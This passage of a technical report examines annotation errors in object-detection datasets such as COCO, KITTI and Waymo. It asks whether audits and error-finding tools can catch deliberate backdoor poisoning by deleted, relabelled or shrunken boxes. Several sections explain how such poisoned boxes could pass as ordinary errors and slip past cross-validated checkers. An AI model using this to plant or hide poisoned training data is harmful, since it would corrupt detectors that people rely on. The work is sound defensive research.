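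Some of COCO's errors don't depend on any rule about crowds or size. Singh and colleagues found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines in the validation set, often one object with two names, such as an armchair labeled both "chair" and "couch". *TIDE* (2020), a toolbox for analyzing detection errors, reports a hand check of the top 100 cases in which a detector had apparently mistaken background for an object, and the annotation was bad in 34 of them. The researchers looked where a missing box was most likely, so 34% isn't an error rate for COCO as a whole.

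### How many of KITTI's missing boxes are mistakes?

KITTI's annotators marked some areas as "don't care" and labeled nothing inside them. The dataset's guidelines also set a minimum height of 25 pixels. Applying such conditions one after another to the 2026 audit removes almost all of the missing boxes:

| Objects counted | Missing boxes | Share of original boxes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22,710 | 57.4% |
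| Outside "don't care" areas | 6,650 | 16.8% |
| Also at least 25 pixels tall | 1,865 | 4.7% |
| Also at least 40 pixels tall | 545 | 1.4% |
| Also with a class probability of at least 80% | 397 | 1.0% |

Under KITTI's own rules, then, the share of missing boxes is about 5%, not 57%.

Annotation errors are more common for pedestrians than for the average object. Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images that originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. They report that between 18% and 49% of pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate, depending on the conditions. The lower figure comes from 97 missing and 109 misplaced boxes. Counting only pedestrians at least 40 pixels tall leaves 42 missing and 87 misplaced boxes, or about 13% by the same formula, which is below the reported range.

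False boxes can also result from how a dataset was made. *AutoVDC* (2025), a system for cleaning annotations, identified 39 clearly wrong boxes in its KITTI test images. Some surrounded objects that were almost completely hidden in the photograph, though the three-dimensional data may well have shown them. Chachuła and colleagues found the same problem in the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of driving recordings. Its annotators used laser measurements and video from several cameras, so they could box a car that isn't visible in a single frame.

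### Errors in driving data from labeling vendors

In *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022), Kang, Arechiga and colleagues audited two driving datasets labeled by commercial vendors. Their method learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are normal for each class. It then looks for objects that a detector tracks consistently over time but no human labeled, and ranks them for an expert to check.

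The researchers found errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes in the Lyft Level 5 dataset. The errors were too numerous to count box by box, so they reported no error rate to compare with COCO's. In a dataset from their own organization, they searched one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 objects that the vendor had missed entirely. That scene had already failed an internal audit, so it may be worse than most. The audit had overlooked a motorcycle that passed close to the car and was visible for less than a second.

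Gaps within a labeled sequence were far rarer. Kang and colleagues found only one case where an object had boxes in some frames but was missing one in another.

Chachuła and colleagues took 10,000 front-camera images from Waymo and reviewed 12% of them by hand. The review reduced the number of boxes in the full set from 230,479 to 229,426, a net loss of 0.5%. If the reviewed images had an average number of boxes, their net loss was about 4%. The actual error rate could be higher, because added boxes offset removed ones. None of these audits covers nuScenes or the Udacity driving dataset.

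### Will a random review find the poison?

If a fraction r of the images is poisoned, a random sample of n images contains at least one poisoned image with a probability of:

1 − (1 − r)^n

For the umbrella attack by Zhao and colleagues, where r is 1.5%, this gives a sample of 200 the 95% chance mentioned earlier. For *TransCAB*, where r is 0.14%, a sample of 500 resized images has about a 51% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3/r images, or about 2,100 for *TransCAB*.

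These figures are the chances that a reviewer opens a poisoned image, but the reviewer may still not recognize it. By the experts' count, COCO is missing about one box per image, so a sample of 200 images would contain about 200 accidental omissions. If the attacker had deleted the boxes of people under umbrellas, the sample would also contain about six deliberate omissions across three images, and each omission would look just like an accidental one.

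If a reviewer recognizes only one poisoned image in ten as suspicious, the formula still applies with r reduced to a tenth. The chance of catching the umbrella attack with 200 images then falls from 95% to 26%.

### Overall rates and group rates

An auditor is much more likely to detect poisoning by comparing groups of objects than by measuring the overall share of missing boxes. Suppose annotators accidentally missed 13% of all objects in a dataset the size of COCO, and an attacker then deletes another 0.4% of the boxes, all around people under umbrellas. The overall share rises to about 13.4%. The experts' estimate for COCO, based on 600 images, had a margin of error of one percentage point, so an audit of that size could not detect the change.

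Now suppose the auditor looks at ten people under umbrellas. At the normal error rate of 13%, one or two of them would lack a box. If errors are independent, eight or more would lack one only about three times in a million, so chance would be a very poor explanation for that result.

The weak point of this calculation is the 13% rate, because umbrellas hide people and annotators may miss people under them more often than others. If annotators accidentally missed 40% of people in such scenes, about one in 80 samples of ten people would have eight or more missing boxes. The auditor would then need a larger sample and a comparison group of people hidden to a similar degree by something other than umbrellas.

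Large differences between object classes also arise without an attacker. When workers re-annotated the Cityscapes validation images, the number of boxes rose by 2% overall but by 59% for bicycles, partly because the original annotators had labeled some rows of bicycles as groups. A high error rate in one class is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove poisoning.

The auditor must also think to check umbrellas. COCO's 80 classes form 3,160 pairs, and each pair can appear in many arrangements. If the auditor tested every pair at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the test would wrongly flag about three pairs. A trigger such as a T-shirt or a yellow helmet is even harder to check, because COCO has no class for it and the auditor can't use the annotation file to find images that contain it.

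The group can be hard to find even when the trigger is a labeled class. If the attacker deletes only the person's box, the auditor can still use the umbrella's box to find the image. In one version of the attack, Zhao and colleagues deleted both boxes, so the auditor has to look for umbrellas in the photographs themselves, by eye or with a detector trained on other data.

Once the auditor has the images, the search takes little time. Workers in the 2026 audit took an average of 2.5 seconds to check a COCO image for one class. At that speed, one person could search all 1,779 umbrella images for people in about 75 minutes. The search would actually take longer, because many of the images used to calculate that average contained no object of the class being checked.

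### Which changes do ordinary errors hide?

Deleted boxes are the easiest manipulation to mistake for ordinary errors, but mostly when the objects are small. Attackers often need to delete boxes around large objects. For example, the trigger that Dunnett and colleagues used fits only on objects at least 40 pixels wide and tall. Among KITTI objects at least 40 pixels tall and outside the ignored areas, missing boxes amount to only 1.0% to 1.4% of the original boxes, so deleting another 2% would more than double that rate. Deletions would be harder to notice in COCO, where the rate is 7.3% even for large, clear objects, though some of those are in crowds.

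In video, the pattern of deletions matters as much as their number. Deleting every box of one car resembles many of the errors that Kang and colleagues found, whereas deleting the car's box in a few frames resembles an error they found once.

Malicious class changes can pass as ordinary annotation errors only when the two classes are similar. Annotators confuse chairs with couches and vans with cars, and reviewers often accept a plausible suggestion. In the 2026 audit, the proposed class for kitchen objects got an average of 90% of the votes when workers saw the proposal, but 73% when they chose a class unprompted. When the object was a person, seeing the proposal made almost no difference.

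Existing annotation errors therefore wouldn't hide a person labeled "stop sign", and a simple count might expose the attack to anyone who knew how many stop signs to expect. COCO's validation images contain 75 boxes for stop signs. If stop signs are equally common in the training set, it has about 1,800. The umbrella attack would add as many as 3,645 more, roughly tripling the total.

False boxes are uncommon in all four datasets, and the ones in COCO usually surround something visible, such as a photograph of a person, a sculpture or a blurry shape. A "person" box on bare ground would therefore stand out. A box with nothing visible inside would be less conspicuous in a driving dataset whose annotators also used laser measurements, because it might mark a hidden car.

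The audits provide the least evidence about resized boxes. Most of the shrunken boxes in *ShrinkBox* would have an IoU above 0.5 with the originals, and such pairs count as matches in the 2026 audit. Differences in annotation style could also hide shrunken boxes, since Sama's annotators drew tighter outlines on average than COCO's. But a change of style affects a whole dataset or one annotator's work. If only the cars with a particular sticker had tight boxes, comparing them with the other cars would reveal the difference.

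## Can software find corrupted boxes before training?

Software can find many accidental errors in a detection dataset, especially wrong class names and missing boxes around clearly visible objects. It is much worse at finding boxes that are slightly the wrong size. There seems to be no published test of these tools on box-poisoning attacks. They may well do worse on poisoned boxes than on accidental errors, because most of them rely on a detector trained on the same annotations it checks.

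### Comparing boxes with confident predictions

The simplest approach is to run a trained detector over the training images and look for confident predictions that conflict with the annotations. Tkachenko, Thyagarajan and Mueller (2023) turn these conflicts into scores in *ObjectLab*. Because a detector may have memorized the errors in images it trained on, they use five-fold cross-validation. They split the dataset into five parts, train five copies of the detector on four parts each, and run each copy on the part left out of its training.

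ObjectLab measures how similar an annotated box is to a predicted one:

similarity = 0.9 × IoU + 0.1 × closeness

Closeness falls from 1 towards 0 as the corners of the boxes move apart, and mainly separates boxes that don't overlap at all. There are three scores, each running from 0 (suspicious) to 1 (sound):

- For missing boxes, the score of each detection with a confidence above 0.95 is its similarity to the nearest annotated box of the same class. If the image has no such box, the score is almost 0.
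- For wrong classes, the score of an annotated box is 1 minus its similarity to the closest detection that gives another class with a confidence above 0.95.
- For misplaced boxes, the score is the similarity to the nearest overlapping detection of the same class.

The method then combines everything into one score per image, so reviewers can start with the worst images. It has no score for false boxes.

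Chachuła and colleagues' method, CLOD, scores false boxes by adapting confident learning, a technique for finding wrong labels in classification data. It groups annotated and predicted boxes into clusters, normally joining boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. It then scores each class in a cluster. If p is the detector's highest confidence in the class, the score is p when an annotated box has that class and 1 − p when none does. Background counts as a class, so a cluster without an annotated box has the label "background". CLOD combines the scores, giving the lowest ones the most weight.

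### Three wrong boxes in one street scene

Suppose an attacker deletes a pedestrian's box, relabels a cyclist as "car", and shrinks the box of a car 20 meters away by a fifth in each direction, as in the earlier *ShrinkBox* example. An unpoisoned detector recognizes all three objects with a confidence of 0.97. Its box for the cyclist has an IoU of 0.9 with the annotation, and its box for the car matches the original annotation.

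| Change | ObjectLab score | CLOD score |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's box deleted | almost 0 | 0.04 |
| Cyclist renamed "car" | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Car's box shrunk | 0.66 | 0.98 |

For the deleted box, the two lowest CLOD scores are 0 for "background" and 0.03 for "pedestrian". The combined score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 1), or about 0.04.

CLOD gives the shrunken box the same score as an untouched one. The box has an IoU of 0.64 with the prediction, so CLOD puts the two in the same cluster, where the score depends only on their classes. ObjectLab gives the shrunken box 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.66, close to the score of about 0.70 it would give a pedestrian's box 10 pixels wide that an annotator drew 2 pixels too far to the right. If the image has nine other boxes that score 0.90, the shrunken box lowers the image's combined location score only from 0.90 to 0.87.

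ObjectLab also depends heavily on its confidence threshold. If the detector's confidence were 0.90 instead of 0.97, ObjectLab would ignore both the pedestrian and the cyclist. By the earlier calculation, 0.90 is the best confidence for a detector trained with a tenth of its boxes missing at random, if positives and negatives count equally.

### Results on simulated errors

Chachuła and colleagues compared the two methods on COCO and Waymo after adding random errors. They report AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong box as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, which is 50% for guessing.

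| Error | CLOD, COCO | ObjectLab, COCO | CLOD, Waymo | ObjectLab, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 71.0% | 52.4% | 70.5% | 56.4% |
| Wrong class | 83.3% | 85.1% | 74.6% | 85.4% |
| Shifted box | 85.5% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| Resized box | 85.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| False box | 89.7% | not scored | 96.7% | not scored |

CLOD found shifted and resized boxes about as often as other errors when they were off by half their dimensions, but did little better than guessing when the changes were small. To catch nearly 80% of the errors, it had to flag just under 10% of the correct boxes, or about 30% when the errors were missing boxes.

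Tkachenko and colleagues checked the 100 COCO training images with the worst ObjectLab scores and found a real error in 71 of them when they used a strong detector, and in 57 when they used Faster R-CNN. They also tested 2,171 COCO images, 251 of which were known to be wrong. A reviewer who opened the 251 images that ObjectLab scored worst would have found 34% of the wrong ones, compared with 17% using CLOD. Each method therefore did better in its own developers' experiments.

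Yu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints*, applied CLOD to four sets of farm images. They report that when 20% of the boxes had errors, it recognized 85% to 90% of missing boxes, 82% to 87% of false ones, 74% to 81% of wrong classes and 67% to 72% of misplaced boxes. They define these rates loosely, but misplaced boxes were again the hardest to find.

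### Ranking boxes by loss

Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, use the training loss as a score. They run a trained two-stage detector on an image and calculate each candidate region's loss against the annotations, as in training, but without updating the network. The score is the sum of the class and position losses from both stages. They also add every annotated box as a candidate, because the detector would otherwise propose no region for a false box drawn on empty road.

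The benchmark uses clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K, with 20% of the boxes altered, 5% for each type of error. The table gives results for one detector, trained either on the original annotations or on annotations with the same kinds of random error. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, given here at the best possible cutoff.

| Error | AUROC, original training | F1, original training | AUROC, noisy training | F1, noisy training |
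|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 94.9% | 41.8% | 91.7% | 37.9% |
| Wrong class | 99.7% | 74.5% | 99.6% | 60.3% |
| Misplaced box | 65.5% | 16.8% | 57.2% | 12.7% |
| False box | 98.5% | 75.0% | 90.6% | 18.0% |

A method can have a high AUROC but a low F1 because errors are rare. The test had over 80,000 candidates and about 850 errors of each type, so wrongly flagging even 1% of the candidates would produce over 800 false alarms, about as many as the errors of one type.

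The result for misplaced boxes is the most relevant to *ShrinkBox*. Schubert and colleagues moved and resized boxes until their IoU with the original was between 0.4 and 0.7, a range that includes many shrunken boxes. The method was only slightly better than guessing at finding these boxes. On a second dataset, made by pasting letters into photographs, the AUROC for misplaced boxes was 99.8%. Results on simple images can therefore greatly overstate how well a tool would work on street scenes.

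### Checks across frames and sensors

Video and extra sensors allow checks that depend less on the boxes being right. Schubert and colleagues describe earlier work on drone video in which a tracking algorithm compared predictions and annotations across consecutive frames, and people reviewed the disagreements. The audit of driving data by Kang and colleagues, described above, also used tracking. These checks can find a box that disappears for a few frames, but they may miss an object that has no boxes in any frame if the detector has also learned to miss it.

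A distance sensor is more useful against shrunken boxes because it can show that a car's box is too small for its distance. *ShrinkBox*'s distance formula is off by 1.69 meters on average. If its errors follow a bell curve, flagging every car that the formula places more than 4 meters beyond the sensor's reading would catch 68% of the shrunken boxes and wrongly flag 3% of the correct ones. If a tenth of the eligible cars were poisoned, about 72% of the flagged boxes would be poisoned. This is only an estimate, but it compares well with the other tools' results on misplaced boxes. The defender would have to fit the formula to trusted boxes.

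### Review by vision-language models

*AutoVDC* adds a check by a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. A DETR detector first lists every mismatch between its predictions and the annotations, counting boxes as matched if their IoU is at least 0.65. The vision-language model then uses a crop of each mismatched box to check whether the box contains the named object and fits it well.

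The researchers added errors to about 30% of the annotations in a KITTI test set. They used a DETR trained on clean annotations, which listed 96% of the errors. The table gives the share of listed errors that each model confirmed:

| Error | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Llama, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing box | 80% | 74% | 95% |
| Wrong class | 95% | 96% | 97% |
| Misplaced box | 59% | 65% | 90% |
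| False box | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Overall, the system had a recall of 80% and a precision of 84% with GPT-4.1. Recall was 92% and precision 94% when it used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on examples of correct and incorrect boxes with written explanations. Newer general-purpose models may need less fine-tuning, since GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash 2.0 are now well behind the leading ones.

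Even a vision-language model that made no mistakes would miss many shrunken boxes, because it only checks disputed ones. The shrunken box of the car at 20 meters has an IoU of 0.64 with the original, just low enough to be listed as disputed. At 50 meters the IoU is 0.83, so the box would never be sent to the model.

### Real errors are harder to find than simulated ones

*AutoVDC* and Schubert et al. mostly measured performance on errors they had added themselves. Penquitt et al. instead used real errors in KITTI's pedestrian boxes. Among pedestrians at least 25 pixels tall whose identity was clear to most annotators, they counted 218 missing and 112 misplaced boxes. The detectors YOLOX and Cascade R-CNN proposed boxes for only 186 and 260 of these 330 errors, respectively. A scoring method can only rank the boxes a detector proposes, so it can't find the rest. Under looser conditions, such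 as counting smaller pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors went undetected.

More elaborate scores often didn't help. MetaDetect, which estimates whether each detection is correct, did better than YOLOX's plain confidence scores but worse than Cascade R-CNN's. ObjectLab did much worse, probably in part because the researchers had removed its 0.95 threshold. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, which tested such methods on four datasets, also concludes that they do well on simulated errors but struggle to achieve both high recall and high precision on real ones.

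For deleted boxes, the simulated tests may be the better guide to poisoning. Detectors often miss the same small or partly hidden objects that annotators miss, but attackers often have to delete the boxes of large, clear objects, which an unpoisoned detector would easily find. The main question is whether the checking detector is unpoisoned.

### What changes when errors are deliberate

Schubert and colleagues prove that, with enough training data, wrong class labels have a higher loss than correct ones. The proof assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong and that the false class is random. Zhao's umbrella attack breaks both assumptions because it relabels nearly every person in the chosen arrangement as a "stop sign". Once a detector has learned this pattern, ranking by loss fails for the same reason as co-teaching, and any remaining correct labels look suspicious instead.

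Suppose the checking detector in the street example has learned all three attacks, each linked to a trigger. It doesn't detect the pedestrian, so it produces no detection that lacks an annotated box. It classifies the cyclist as a car and predicts the shrunken box for the car, both of which match the annotation file. ObjectLab and CLOD would then flag none of the three errors.

Ordinary cross-validation doesn't solve this problem. It prevents a detector from memorizing an error in the image it is checking, but the detector can still learn the same error from other images. If Zhao's 1,779 poisoned images are spread evenly over five parts, each copy of the detector trains on about 1,420 of them. They still make up 1.5% of its training images, above the 0.9% at which the attack's success rate leveled off.

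Splitting the data by source might work better. If one labeling team made all the malicious edits, a detector trained only on other teams' images would not have learned the backdoor. None of these papers tests this kind of split, and it wouldn't help if the attacker had edited the merged annotation file.

Automatic correction can make the poisoning worse. Yu and colleagues train a detector on the annotations they want to check, then delete any suspicious box where the detector finds no object and add a box for each detection that matches no existing box and has a confidence above 0.9. If the detector had learned to miss people in a certain T-shirt, this procedure could delete the few correct boxes that the attacker had left around them. If it had learned to see objects wherever a trigger appears, the procedure could add false boxes there.

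A detector used to check annotations could still expose a backdoor that it has only partly learned. In the class-change tests by Dunnett and colleagues, for example, FCOS often predicted both the true and the false class. ObjectLab would flag such an object if the confidence in the true class exceeded 0.95, even though the detector also predicted the false label.

It may also help to look for examples that are unusually easy to learn. Anti-Backdoor Learning, a defense for image classifiers that Abbasi and colleagues include in their survey, treats examples with a low loss early in training as likely poison. This approach is less suitable for deleted boxes, because no annotated box is left to rank.

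### A checking model that has never seen the poison

A detector trained on separate, trusted data would not share the backdoor, but its classes and labeling rules may differ, and it may make more mistakes on unfamiliar images. It can still be useful even if it misses some poisoned boxes.

Suppose such a detector finds half of all missing boxes in COCO's training images, including half of the roughly 3,600 that Zhao's deletion attack removed. COCO also lacks about one box per image by accident, according to the experts' count described earlier, so the detector would flag about 59,000 accidental omissions and 1,800 malicious ones. Only 3% of the flagged boxes would be malicious, so reviewers might never suspect an attack. Restoring all the flagged boxes could still disarm the backdoor, because half of the affected people under umbrellas would have boxes again. The best confidence for these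 people would rise from 0 to 0.5 with equal weights, or to 0.91 with DETR's low background weight.

This estimate assumes that the detector finds people under umbrellas as easily as other missing objects. It also assumes that the first-stage detector is independent of the poisoned data. In *AutoVDC*, the vision-language model has probably never seen the poison, but a backdoored DETR would not list the missing person as a dispute. *AutoVDC* does test a DETR trained on random errors in the driving dataset nuImages. That DETR listed 86% of the errors, but only 19% of the items on its list were real errors. The fine-tuned Llama raised precision to 78%, with a final recall of 77%. This result is weak evidence about deliberate poisoning, because random errors don't teach the detector a consistent false rule.

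### Looking for patches instead of wrong boxes

Clean-annotation poisoning adds no annotation errors for these tools to find, so a defender has to examine the images instead. *AutoDetect*, from the Dutch research organization TNO, does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The researchers trained it on ordinary COCO images, so it should reconstruct an unusual patch poorly. The method resizes each image to 320 by 320 pixels, averages the reconstruction error over every 25-by-25-pixel square, and flags the image if its worst square is far outside the normal range.

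The test data came from COCO, Pascal VOC 2007 and MilCivVeh, a collection of 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. Each test image appeared once unaltered and once with a colorful, slightly transparent patch at a random position. The AUROC was 96.5% on COCO, 97.0% on VOC and 94.1% on MilCivVeh. TRACE, a method from *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025), scored 92.4% on COCO and 93.9% on VOC, but it needs a trained detector and checks images while the detector is in use.

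The method detects small patches less reliably. With 25-pixel squares, the AUROC on COCO was 80% for 20-pixel patches and 53% for 15-pixel ones. Smaller squares helped with 15-pixel patches, but 10-pixel patches remained hard to find at any setting. A patch showing a banana with a white border was also harder to detect than a high-contrast chessboard patch.

Half of the test images were poisoned, which makes the results look better than they would in practice. On VOC, the method classified 95% of the images correctly. If it misclassified 5% of clean images and 5% of poisoned images in a dataset where 1% of images were poisoned, only 16% of the flagged images would be poisoned. The researchers did not remove flagged images and retrain a detector, so the effect of filtering on a backdoor is unknown.

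In the same study, Chan's global class-change attack worked poorly on the military images. With 30% of the images poisoned, its attack success rate was at most 39%, and in many cases the detectors gave clean images the false class just as often. The researchers suspect that the wrong labels, rather than the patch, caused most of the errors.

*AutoDetect* looks only for patches and ignores the annotations. It might find the noise squares that Cheng and colleagues put in the background, although nobody has reported testing this. It is unlikely to flag a photograph of a person under an umbrella, which contains no patch. If poison passes every check before training, a user can still inspect the trained detector for backdoors, as Wang and colleagues do, or clean each incoming image with the defense by Zeng and colleagues.

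### An experiment that would settle the question

Pascal VOC and KITTI would be good datasets for testing these tools on deliberate poison. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* provides new annotations for their training images, so researchers would know which errors were already there. They could add Chan's three kinds of edit to VOC, along with an annotation-only attack on people with dogs, an arrangement that Lin and colleagues used. They could add shrunken boxes to KITTI. For comparison, they could make the same number of similar edits to randomly chosen boxes in a second copy of each dataset.

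They would then run each error-finding tool with three checking detectors: one using ordinary cross-validation on the poisoned data, one using folds split by source, and one trained on separate, trusted data. The main measure would be the share of altered boxes found after reviewing a fixed number of flagged boxes, such as 1,000. If ordinary cross-validation found random edits but missed the poison, and the trusted detector found both, the shared training data would be the likely cause of the misses.

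The researchers should also correct the flagged boxes, retrain the detector and measure the ASR again, because the share of boxes found doesn't determine whether a backdoor remains. Restoring half of the deleted boxes could be enough to stop a disappearance attack. But if reviewers removed 90% of the false boxes around a trigger, the confidence for a false object there that minimizes the training loss would still be 0.53 with DETR's background weight.
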